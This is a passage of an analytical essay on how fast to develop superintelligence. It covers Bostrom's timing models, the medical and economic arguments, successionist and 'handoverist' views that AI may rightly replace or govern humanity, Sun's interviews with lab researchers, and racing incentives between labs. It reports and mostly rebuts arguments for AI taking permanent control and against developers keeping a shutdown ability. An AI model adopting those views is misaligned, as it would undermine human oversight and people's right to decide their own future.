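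Other assumptions matter as much. Two cases from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds them one at a time:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | None |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Life after superintelligence is also twice as good | None | None |
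| Each extra year also adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

In the second case, the choice between launching superintelligence at once and waiting a generation depends on how good life with it would be, which nobody knows.

Bostrom's most useful suggestion is that, in many of his scenarios, developers should build a system capable of AGI quickly and then wait a few months to a few years before fully releasing it, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because developers can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. The plan is closer to Buterin's emergency brake than to Andreessen's rejection of any deceleration. It depends on a company that has just won a race being willing to stop. Bostrom himself says the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a leader who paused alone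 for a year would probably lose the lead.

### The reaction to Bostrom

Bostrom insists that his analysis does not support any particular policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nevertheless introduced the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2026), by saying that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it", though he noted that a late pause might make sense. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, classes the paper as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

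Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong objected mainly to what it leaves out. People alive today want their children to live well and humanity to continue, so a calculation that counts only their own years misrepresents even their own interests. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to survive, which is a reason to hurry, and that governments in practice care far more about present citizens than about distant generations. This is true, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct. Others pointed out that superintelligence could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, and Bostrom's models do not include such outcomes.

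Bostrom's strongest moral argument concerns the old, the sick and the very poor. They have less to lose from a gamble on AI and more to gain, and many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off. If a comfortable 30-year-old asks for a twenty-year pause, most of the resulting harm would fall on these groups.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers wealth as well as survival. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

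A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from another year of AI then equals the gain. Suppose this ratio starts at six. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

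Under the second assumption, the case for speed rests much more on cures than on growth. Material abundance justifies very little danger to people who are already comfortable, but Jones found that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates, because longer life doesn't lose its value the way a second car does. If AI doubled life expectancy, a planner who cared only about expected years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

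### Whether AI sets the pace of medicine

The claim that delay causes 60 million deaths a year assumes that AI could prevent those deaths and that delaying AI by a year would delay cures by a year. The evidence so far is encouraging but on a far smaller scale. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose the drug's biological target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients, and it did not test whether the drug helps people live longer.

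A month later OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant to check their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. But their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

Both results came from AI far short of superintelligence, and a pause on the most powerful general systems would not have to stop such work. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and must then reach billions of people. If trials and hospitals are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI might delay cures by only three months, and the 0.73-point threshold would fall to 0.18 points.

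An accelerationist can reply that better AI would also shorten the trials, by picking drugs that are more likely to work, and that today's systems are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. Delay could cause deaths even if the benefits are years away. The philosopher Toby Ord said in a July 2026 podcast interview, *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, that transformative AI was likely a decade away. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to deaths in the late 2030s instead of now, and those deaths would matter just as much. But a long wait also gives ordinary medicine more time to find the cures first. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing drugs would change his answer, and writes that it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 per cent within five years.

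### Whether delay buys safety

If waiting doesn't make AI safer, people die during the delay for nothing. Andreessen expects a ban to fail because AI is only "math and code", which anyone can learn, and because stopping it everywhere would take a totalitarian world government. He also fears that China would carry on and win. Bostrom lists subtler ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or exempt the armed forces, which would move the work into secret military projects. Chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent if each generation of leaders found a reason to wait a little longer.

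These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Ord thinks that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible, and training the largest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. Safety research can also be sped up. A government that funded more of it during a pause, and required tests before release, could expect a year to bring more progress on safety than if it simply ordered companies to stop. In the second case in the table above, risk fell so slowly that waiting often seemed pointless, but the slow fall is also a reason to speed up safety research.

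### Whether the risk is small

Andreessen doesn't need to worry about any of this, because he thinks AI will never try to kill anyone. He writes that it is "not alive" and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If the total risk were below 0.73 per cent, a one-year delay could not remove enough risk to meet the threshold for present lives.

Andreessen's toaster comparison doesn't address what his opponents fear. A chess program isn't alive and has no desires, but it will still take your queen because its designers built it to find winning moves. A more capable system that pursued a badly chosen goal could do harm in the same way. Andreessen makes a better point when he asks what would prove the doomers wrong. People who predict catastrophe should be able to name results that would lower their estimates, such as years in which powerful systems behaved well even when they had the chance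 to misbehave and doing so would have served their goals.

But an unproven risk can still be large, and Andreessen has to be nearly certain for his conclusion to hold. Someone who was 95 per cent sure that Andreessen was right, and thought the chance of extinction was 20 per cent if he was wrong, would put the overall risk at 1 per cent. A year of work that removed three-quarters of that risk would be worth the delay, even if AI could prevent every death on Earth.

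## The view that AI may rightly replace humanity

Andreessen and Bostrom disagree about how much danger is worth accepting for cures and growth, but both treat human extinction as a loss. Some people in the Bay Area AI scene don't see it that way. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the dominant form of intelligence. In some versions humans survive with little power, and in others they die out. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir".

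Talk of AI replacing people can express four different positions:

- **Prediction.** AI will replace humanity, whether or not that is good.
- **Indifference.** It doesn't much matter whether humans or AIs run the future.
- **Conditional welcome.** Replacement would be good if the successor had the right qualities, such as consciousness.
- **Unconditional welcome.** Replacement would be good whatever the successor was like.

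Expecting AI to take over does not make someone a successionist, because people can dread what they expect. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects it to rule over people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better than everyone dying.

Elon Musk has come to write more favourably about humans serving as a bootloader for AI, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, though he thought it increasingly probable. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and a reply from the AI critic Gary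 Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Marcus may have read too much into one sentence, since Musk didn't say what should happen to people, but it would be odd for Musk to call this outcome a "success" if he still feared it.

### Page, Sutton, Faggella and the *Notes*

Musk's early worry owed something to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page argued that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark tells the story in his book *Life 3.0*, and Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats it from a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price. Tegmark adds that Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon. The accounts of this exchange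 come from Tegmark and Musk, and Page has said little about it in public. In Tegmark's telling, Page thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people left digital minds free. His welcome depended on a good outcome, but he was so sure of one that this condition would rule out hardly any successor.

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on training machines by trial, error and reward. He told Price that there is nothing "sacred" about humanity and that most species go extinct. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". His welcome is therefore conditional too. Sutton is influential as a scientist, but as Landymore points out, he doesn't run a large technology company or design its models.

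Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, has done the most to turn the condition into a programme. In TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines a "worthy successor" as an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, discussed the idea on Faggella's podcast in an episode called *If they're conscious, we should step aside*.

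*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is harder to place. Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the substrate being the physical material that a mind runs on. A person who had copied her own mind into a computer could agree with that, but Verdon and bayeslord seem to go further. They contrast their view with transhumanism, which seeks to enhance human beings, and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. They want the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to move into machines so that it can spread to the stars. Their welcome for AI depends on that light surviving, but they argue that competition will ensure this without anyone's help, so in practice the welcome is nearly unconditional. Most of their followers seem not to share this position. Informal polls from 2023 suggest that only about 15 per cent of people who used the e/acc label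 would accept an outcome in which everyone died.

Nick Land and the writer Ginevra Lily Davis come closest to welcoming humanity's replacement by AI unconditionally. Land finds joy in a future with nothing human in it. Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which Teslo calls the best account of this impulse, suggests that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose.

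The philosopher Émile Torres objects that the word "successionism" hides a related view. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by AI but hope to become digital beings themselves. Torres counts Sam Altman among them because Altman has written about merging with machines and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out in that future too, because its rulers would find them useless and in the way.

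This prediction is too confident. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation able to use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans. But humans have wiped out many species they could have saved with little effort, so people would be safe only if the new rulers also cared about them.

### Whether a successor would be conscious

The case for replacement usually runs as follows:

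1. A being's worth depends on its intelligence or consciousness and not on its species.
2. Future AI will have far more intelligence or consciousness than humans.
3. A world that AI dominates will therefore contain at least as much of value as ours, and losing our place in it is no disaster.

If the successor had no experiences, nothing that happened to it could be good or bad for it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described such a future as a "Disneyland without children", full of economic and technical marvels that nobody enjoys. Verdon and bayeslord say that consciousness arrives once intelligence passes a threshold, and that more scale will produce it, but they give no argument for this.

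Scientists disagree about whether an AI could be conscious. According to functionalist theories, a system is conscious if it processes information in the right way, whatever it is made of. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, and its supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. The same AI could therefore be conscious according to one theory but not the other, and making it more intelligent would not settle the question.

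Asking an AI whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question either. *The memetics of AI successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) describes two opposite pressures on what chatbots write about themselves. AI companies often instruct them to deny being conscious, but where companies exert less control, the personas that spread best are those that claim to be conscious and win their users' sympathy.

In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord dismiss the worry in one line, saying that "zombie" forms of higher intelligence would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves like a conscious one but experiences nothing. Thermodynamics doesn't support the claim, since the equations of Crooks and England contain no term for experience. Evolution doesn't support it either if the zombie behaves exactly like its conscious rival, because success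 in competition depends only on what a system does.

Verdon and bayeslord therefore need consciousness to make a practical difference. It may do so, since evolution produced conscious animals, and experience may help a brain combine information and plan. But engineers aren't limited to living cells or to the roughly 20 watts a human brain runs on, and they may find another route to the same abilities, just as they built aircraft that don't flap their wings. Chess programs beat every human player, though few researchers think the programs experience anything. If designers could get the same abilities with less energy by leaving consciousness out, competition would tend to eliminate it.

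Even if conscious AI would beat unconscious AI, that advantage protects the future only if both exist and compete. An unconscious system that came first could displace humans and then stop anyone from building a rival. A conscious successor might also be miserable, which would be worse than having no experiences at all.

These doubts give successionists a reason to wait. As in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, a delay loses only a tiny fraction of a very long future, unless something else ends humanity first. If that danger is 0.1 per cent a year, ten years of research on machine consciousness would need to raise the chance of a conscious, flourishing successor by at most one percentage point to justify the wait. That seems modest, given how little anyone knows about the subject now.

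### Whether intelligence confers worth

Successionists often treat consciousness and intelligence as interchangeable. Faggella's definition lists intelligence and then adds moral value "subsequently", as if moral value followed from intelligence. Few people reason this way about other humans and conclude that a Nobel laureate's toothache matters more than a toddler's, or that a clever person may take a less clever person's house.

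The philosopher Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in the 1970s, in defence of animals. He argued that a being's suffering counts equally whatever its species, basing this on the capacity to suffer, not on intelligence. Applied to AI, the argument supports taking a conscious machine's interests seriously. It gives no reason to count a human's interests for less, so Page could not have used it to show that humans should give way. It would be a good reply to someone who thought a suffering machine didn't matter at all, but Musk can want humanity to survive without thinking that.

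People may also care about humanity without thinking it superior, as parents favour their own children without believing that other children are worth less. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who come to manage the Earth and might conclude that the Earth would be better without us. Williams thought someone who took the aliens' side would have misunderstood what ethics is for. Successionists can reply that racists also appeal to loyalty. But racists appeal to loyalty to deny other people an equal place, and wanting one's own kind to survive doesn't require that.

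Verdon and bayeslord argue that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species had feared the branches that grew from it. This is true, but a new branch doesn't require the old one to die. Chimpanzees and humans descend from the same apes, and both are still here. The *Notes* also praise variety as the key to adaptability, which is a reason to keep humans alongside whatever comes next. A reader's comment under *Alignment and succession* makes the same point with an engineered forest where the trees grow handholds for climbers and the bears never attack. The commenter would love such a forest, but wouldn't want it to replace the others.

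Reaching the stars doesn't require replacing humanity either. Voyager 1, one of the fastest probes ever launched, would need about 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star beyond the Sun. Machines could survive such a journey far more easily than people could, which is a good reason to send them. But they could go without taking anything from the people who stay behind.

### What people alive now are owed, and who may decide

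Killing people wrongs them even if it increases total happiness. Most people would think it wrong to kill 8.2 billion humans to make room for an AI successor, even if it were conscious, happy and worth more than all of us. They likewise think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs.

A successionist can avoid this objection by imagining a peaceful end. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and humanity would die out in about 33 generations, or 1,000 years. Nobody would have to die early. Some people would still regret the end of humanity, but it is much harder to say whom it would wrong. However, such a future depends on billions of free choices over centuries, and it has little in common with the acceleration that e/acc's founders call for.

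Sutton compares AI to children. "When you have a child," he asked Price, "would you want a button" that could turn them off if they did wrong? Parents would not want one, but children start weak, take many years to grow up, and enter a world of laws, police and other adults who can restrain them. Parents also have no right to raise a child who they think may kill the neighbours. Similarly, a company that builds a successor to humanity decides for everyone else.

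Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, says its supporters tend to avoid the questions of who has the right to decide and whether replacement should go ahead if living people refuse. Many people would refuse, judging by a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults that Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world*. Of those polled, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI.

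A poll can't settle a moral question, and majorities have often been wrong about whose interests count. That is a good reason to overrule a majority that mistreats others, but a much weaker reason to overrule people on whether they and their children should have a future. Humans already exist and can be wronged, while AIs that are never built can't be, which answers a successionist who might object that those AIs deserve a vote too.

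### The mansion party and Sun's conversations

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, drawing on a report in Wired, describes how the guests discussed a "posthuman transition" in which people would hand power, and perhaps existence itself, to a superhuman intelligence. Speakers argued that AI might discover deeper, universal values that humans have never known. They also said that developers should teach machines to pursue "the good" or risk enslaving something that can suffer. Faggella invoked the philosophers Spinoza and Nietzsche.

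Faggella told Wired that people at the big labs know AGI will probably end humanity but don't talk about it, because "the incentives don't permit it". He also called his project "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", which is consistent with his philosophy, since a rushed successor might not be a worthy one. He said the guests at his party included founders of companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". But this is a host's description of his own party, and people can attend out of curiosity or to meet investors without sharing the host's views. Faggella, the movement's chief promoter, seems to think his view is rare. When a speaker at a similar symposium in New York argued that AI could remain just a tool, Faggella replied that the speaker was probably in "the only room in the country" where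 most people disagreed.

Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives in San Francisco and reports on its AI scene, heard similar views in private. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a man at a conference who said that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI. He was more worried that "the monkeys," meaning humans, would still be in charge.

Another influential figure suggested to Sun that people without work might wear virtual-reality headsets and enjoy perfectly personalised entertainment. He compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like. Nozick invented it to show that people want more from life than pleasure, since most would refuse to plug in. When Sun asked whether anyone wanted such a world, the man said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with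 each other in 1,000 years than in what happened to humans next year.

Sun calls these views "successionist-lite". The first man preferred AI rule, while the second was close to indifferent. She didn't name them because the conversations were off the record, so nobody else can check how serious they were or how much power they have. She also stressed that the view is niche and that she doesn't think it is common inside the labs. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, likewise told Price that few people hold the belief, but said that they occupy "stations of great influence".

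No proper survey has measured how many AI researchers are successionists. The closest thing to a figure is an estimate that Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave from memory in 2023. He recalled that, of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed human extinction, more than 5 per cent thought it morally acceptable and about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. The true share could be much lower, because he was counting only people who happened to discuss extinction with him, and striking opinions are easier to remember.

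Kulveit suggests that the view might spread among people who build AI because many of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet want to think of themselves as good. Believing that replacement is a noble outcome resolves this conflict. He expects the pressure to resolve it to be strongest close to the labs, but says more people do so in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that careful people should build AGI first. This fits Sun's impression that successionism is uncommon in the labs, though neither has measured how common it is.

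### Handing over control

A much larger group wants humans to survive but would let AI run the world for them. Teslo calls this "handoverism". Its supporters justify it mainly by its benefits for people, while successionists appeal to the worth of the AI itself. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that people should aim for the right kind of handoff, in which AIs make most high-stakes moral decisions, and should worry mainly about the wrong kind.

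According to Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published the essay that Williams cites, so her estimate is an impression. It also doesn't measure support for successionism, since someone can want a benevolent AI to govern because they think it would protect humans best.

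The dispute became public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that other companies' executives were attacking a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) names Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman among those who warned against a handover or a loss of control. Amodei called the charge "absurd". In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

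Williams doesn't believe the denial, and argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements. He criticizes all the labs, arguing that companies that reject a handover have no workable plan for keeping control of a superintelligence, and that the only better plan he knows is not to build one. If he is right, a company that sincerely opposes a handover could still cause one.

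### How successionism changes a risk estimate

Successionists may agree that humans are likely to lose control permanently and still not consider it a disaster. Suppose three researchers all think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will take control permanently, and that half of those cases would produce a conscious, flourishing successor. They will give different figures for p(doom) even though they expect the same events. The one who wants humans to stay in charge will say 30 per cent, the one who would welcome a worthy successor will say 15 per cent, and the one who would welcome any successor will say zero.

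A low p(doom) is therefore ambiguous unless the question specifies which outcomes count. The best-known survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023, gave human extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, so respondents who didn't consider extinction extremely bad had no obvious way to say so.

The difference also affects which arguments can change a person's mind. Better evidence that AI will escape human control might persuade Andreessen to slow down, because he assumes it won't when he argues for speed. The same evidence would not sway an unconditional successionist. Someone who would welcome only a worthy successor might support a delay, as Faggella does, but would want researchers to use the delay to study consciousness and value as well as control.

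Sun finds this troubling because policy on AI safety is hard to make if the people involved can't agree that humans should stay in control of their governments. Most safety rules are based on that goal, including the requirement in California's SB 1047 that developers be able to shut a model down. Someone who shares Sutton's view of AI as humanity's child could accept every technical claim behind such a rule and still think it wrong to give developers that ability.

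## Inevitability, racing and a stake in the future

Many people who build frontier AI think human control could end and would regard that as a disaster, but they continue to build it. Jasmine Sun, who heard the remark about "the monkeys" still being in charge, has spent much of 2026 asking them why they continue.

### Sun's interviews

Sun worked at the newsletter company Substack for four years, mostly as a product manager, and many of her friends work in AI. For a personal project, she had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked how they thought AI would affect the world and how hopeful they were.

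Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old in America who gets Bs at school and seldom thinks about AI. Almost all said they had no idea. Libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics all expected few jobs to be left for someone like that. Sun also told 80,000 Hours that lab researchers quite often put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 per cent. She said she probably wouldn't build a technology if she believed that about it, so she asked them whether their work felt dissonant.

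That spring she published an essay in the New York Times, "Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass". It drew on more than 50 interviews, according to Sun (2026), in *notes on AI, labor, and China*, but some of these were with economists and policy experts rather than lab researchers.

People will say things anonymously that they wouldn't say under their own names. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex (Truex, *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*), Sun said that people at labs and venture capital firms had urged her to publicise the risks because their employers restricted what they could say. Her interviews are good evidence that some people in the labs have certain reasons, and of how they connect them.

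Sun's conversations are poor evidence of how common each reason is. Her acquaintances are not a random sample, and people who agree to talk for an hour about AI's effects may have more doubts than their colleagues. Some of what she heard was also second-hand. One unnamed contact told her that unnamed chief executives had said they were replacing overseas contractors with AI first because this would cause less of a backlash. People can also be wrong about their own motives, and a researcher who took a job for the money may sincerely remember taking it to help cure cancer.

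### Hope for a better world

The reason researchers gave Sun most often was the hope that AGI could end disease, make goods very cheap and free people from jobs they dislike. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for building the technology. Dario Amodei has personal reasons for this hope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

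Someone who expects benefits on this scale might reasonably accept some danger, but that doesn't determine how fast to go. Later in the same essay, Amodei asks for a slowdown. The researchers are also taking risks on behalf of people who may not want the benefits. Sun found that AI researchers in San Francisco looked forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure, whereas a universal basic income polls badly with Americans, most of whom want to work.

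### Techno-determinism

Another reason troubled Sun more, which was that many people in the industry believe somebody will build AGI whatever any one person or company decides. This belief, called techno-determinism, can mean that a technology will arrive eventually, that it will arrive at about the same time no matter who drops out, or that it will take the same form no matter who builds it.

Of the three claims, history best supports the one about eventual arrival. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell. The other two claims are weaker. Sun points out that the internet's designers, including Vint Cerf, chose open protocols so that networks in different countries could connect. She also describes how DeepMind nearly ran out of money early on, when investors thought its founders were mad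 to pursue superintelligence without a business plan. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund backed them because he found the idea exciting. Without him, another company might have taken DeepMind's place a few years later, but a few years matter a great deal if safety research needs time.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technology follows money and laws affect where the money is. People who call AI inevitable sometimes still treat its pace as a choice. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI was "both turbulent and inevitable", but eight months later he was asking companies to slow down. The two statements are compatible if he meant that AI is certain to arrive, but not by any particular date.

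Techno-determinism can also be self-fulfilling, because nobody will try to slow AI down if everyone in the United States and China believes it can't be done. Sun met the same resignation in China, where people assumed that AI was coming and learned to use it so as not to fall behind.

### The permanent underclass

Some researchers also wanted to own part of the future they were building. In the Bay Area AI scene, this wish goes with talk of a "permanent underclass". Workers can ask for wages because employers need them. If machines could do every job better and more cheaply, people who already owned capital could use machines instead, and everyone else would lose the usual way of earning a living and moving up, as would their children. The word "underclass" goes back to the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who used it in 1963 amid fears about automation. In *Notes on the permanent underclass*, michael-dean-k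 notes that people now tell each other they have two or three years to escape.

Sun calls it a meme and an exaggeration, and doubts that most people in Silicon Valley believe it literally. But most people she knew in the AI industry expected AI to increase inequality and put many people out of work within a few years.

They may be wrong. Most economists do not expect the extreme scenario, and Sun suspects that AI researchers generalise too readily from software, the only work many of them have done. Programming is unusually easy to automate because the internet is full of examples, the information needed for the task is already on the computer, and anyone can check whether a program runs. Little of this is true of nursing. Sun says she has no idea how AI will affect work in the very long term.

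Sun's evidence that the idea changes behaviour comes mostly from conversations. Young technology workers told her they had to take a particular job to escape the permanent underclass. A friend doing an AI doctorate at Berkeley said that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and join AI labs, and had chosen dissertation topics to suit. Sun also saw independent writers and policy advocates leave for the labs.

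The Berkeley story is second-hand and concerns one cohort at a university close to the industry. Very high pay could explain why students left, as could the labs' computers, which no university can match. Sun accepts that some of this is ordinary love of money but thinks the fear explains the scale of the movement. Testing that would require comparing students with similar job offers to see whether those who feared the underclass were more likely to leave.

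The fear makes ordinary ambition more urgent, because a student who thinks wages are about to disappear will see shares in a lab as insurance. But the shares protect her only against unemployment and are worthless if AI kills everyone. Joining a lab also slightly speeds up the development of the technology she fears.

### How financial stakes affect judgement

Owning a share of a company may change how people judge its dangers. In a 1995 experiment, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They tried to agree on a settlement, and each predicted what a judge would award. Those playing the motorcyclist predicted higher awards, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. When people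 knew their side before they read the file, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards, which suggests that having a side changed how they read the evidence.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, offers similar evidence. It examines the homes that managers in the American mortgage securities business bought and sold for themselves between 2004 and 2006. If they had known a crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively, so they seem to have believed in the market they earned their living from. This doesn't prove that their pay caused the belief, because optimists may have been more likely to choose the job.

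Neither study is about AI. If stakes worked the same way at the labs, employees would give low estimates of the risk, but some of the people Sun interviewed gave high estimates. They might have given even higher estimates if they held no shares. The shares could also affect what employees do without changing their estimates, since employees who resign usually give up stock they have not yet earned.

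Money also affects what executives say in public. Sun observed that Amodei and Sam Altman softened their warnings about lost jobs as their companies prepared to go public, and she concluded that the earlier warnings had been sincere. But she also said executives once had reason to exaggerate their concern about safety, because the researchers they wanted to hire cared about it. Their statements in either period may therefore not reflect what they believed.

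### "If I don't, they will"

In Sun's account, a worried researcher at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic left the race, so she may as well stay and help build something safer. This argument combines three claims: that others would build AGI just as fast, that her own part makes no difference, and that her joining makes the result safer.

The last two contradict each other, because someone whose work changes nothing can't make anything safer. She can consistently believe that AGI will come at about the same time whatever she does, but that its safety depends on who builds it. Amodei (2026) takes this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

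The claim that others would be just as fast is plausible for one researcher, and fairly plausible for one lab when its rivals are only months behind. It is much less plausible for everyone who uses the argument taken together, because the labs would lose many of their best people if they all stopped work. Rivals' speed isn't fixed either, because each lab hurries partly to keep up with the others.

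The labs' spending on staff is evidence against the claim that one person makes no difference. Sun mentions pay packages of $100 million for star researchers, which no company would offer if the next candidate were just as good. An ordinary employee matters less, but a small share of a very large harm can still be large. If 10,000 people together raised the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, an equal share would be 0.001 points, or 82,000 expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion. If a replacement would have done 99 per cent of the same work, the figure falls to 820. The same calculation applies to the lives that AI might save, so it isn't an argument for resigning, but it does show that being only one person is a weak excuse.

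The claim that careful builders make AI safer is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Sun gives examples of choices that depended on Amodei's beliefs, such as refusing to sell to Chinese companies. But a lab has to stay near the front to have much influence, and that pushes its rivals to go faster. Karpf wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the race. A researcher who relies on this argument could at least decide in advance what would make her leave, such as her lab releasing a model that had failed the lab's own safety tests.

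### A race between two labs

Whole companies face a similar problem, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Two labs, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, they share it equally. If only one races, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster that destroys the market is 10 per cent if both slow down and 30 per cent if either of them races. If both slow down, for example, each can expect 90 per cent of 50, or 45. In each cell A's expected income comes first:

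| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| A races | 56, 14 | 35, 35 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (56 against 45) or races (35 against 14). B's position is the same, so both race and get 35, although both would prefer the 45 they would get if they both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A does better by racing even if it is sure that B will slow down. A fine of more than 21 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each, whatever the other does.

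In this table a disaster costs the labs only their income. But the people who run them would presumably mind dying. If each lab also counts a disaster as a loss of 100, the payoffs become:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 35, 35 | −16, 26 |
| A races | 26, −16 | 5, 5 |

Now A should slow down if it is more than 70 per cent confident that B will too, and race if it is less confident than that. An inspection scheme that raised A's confidence from 60 to 80 per cent would therefore lead A to slow down instead of race, whereas it could not change A's choice in the first table.

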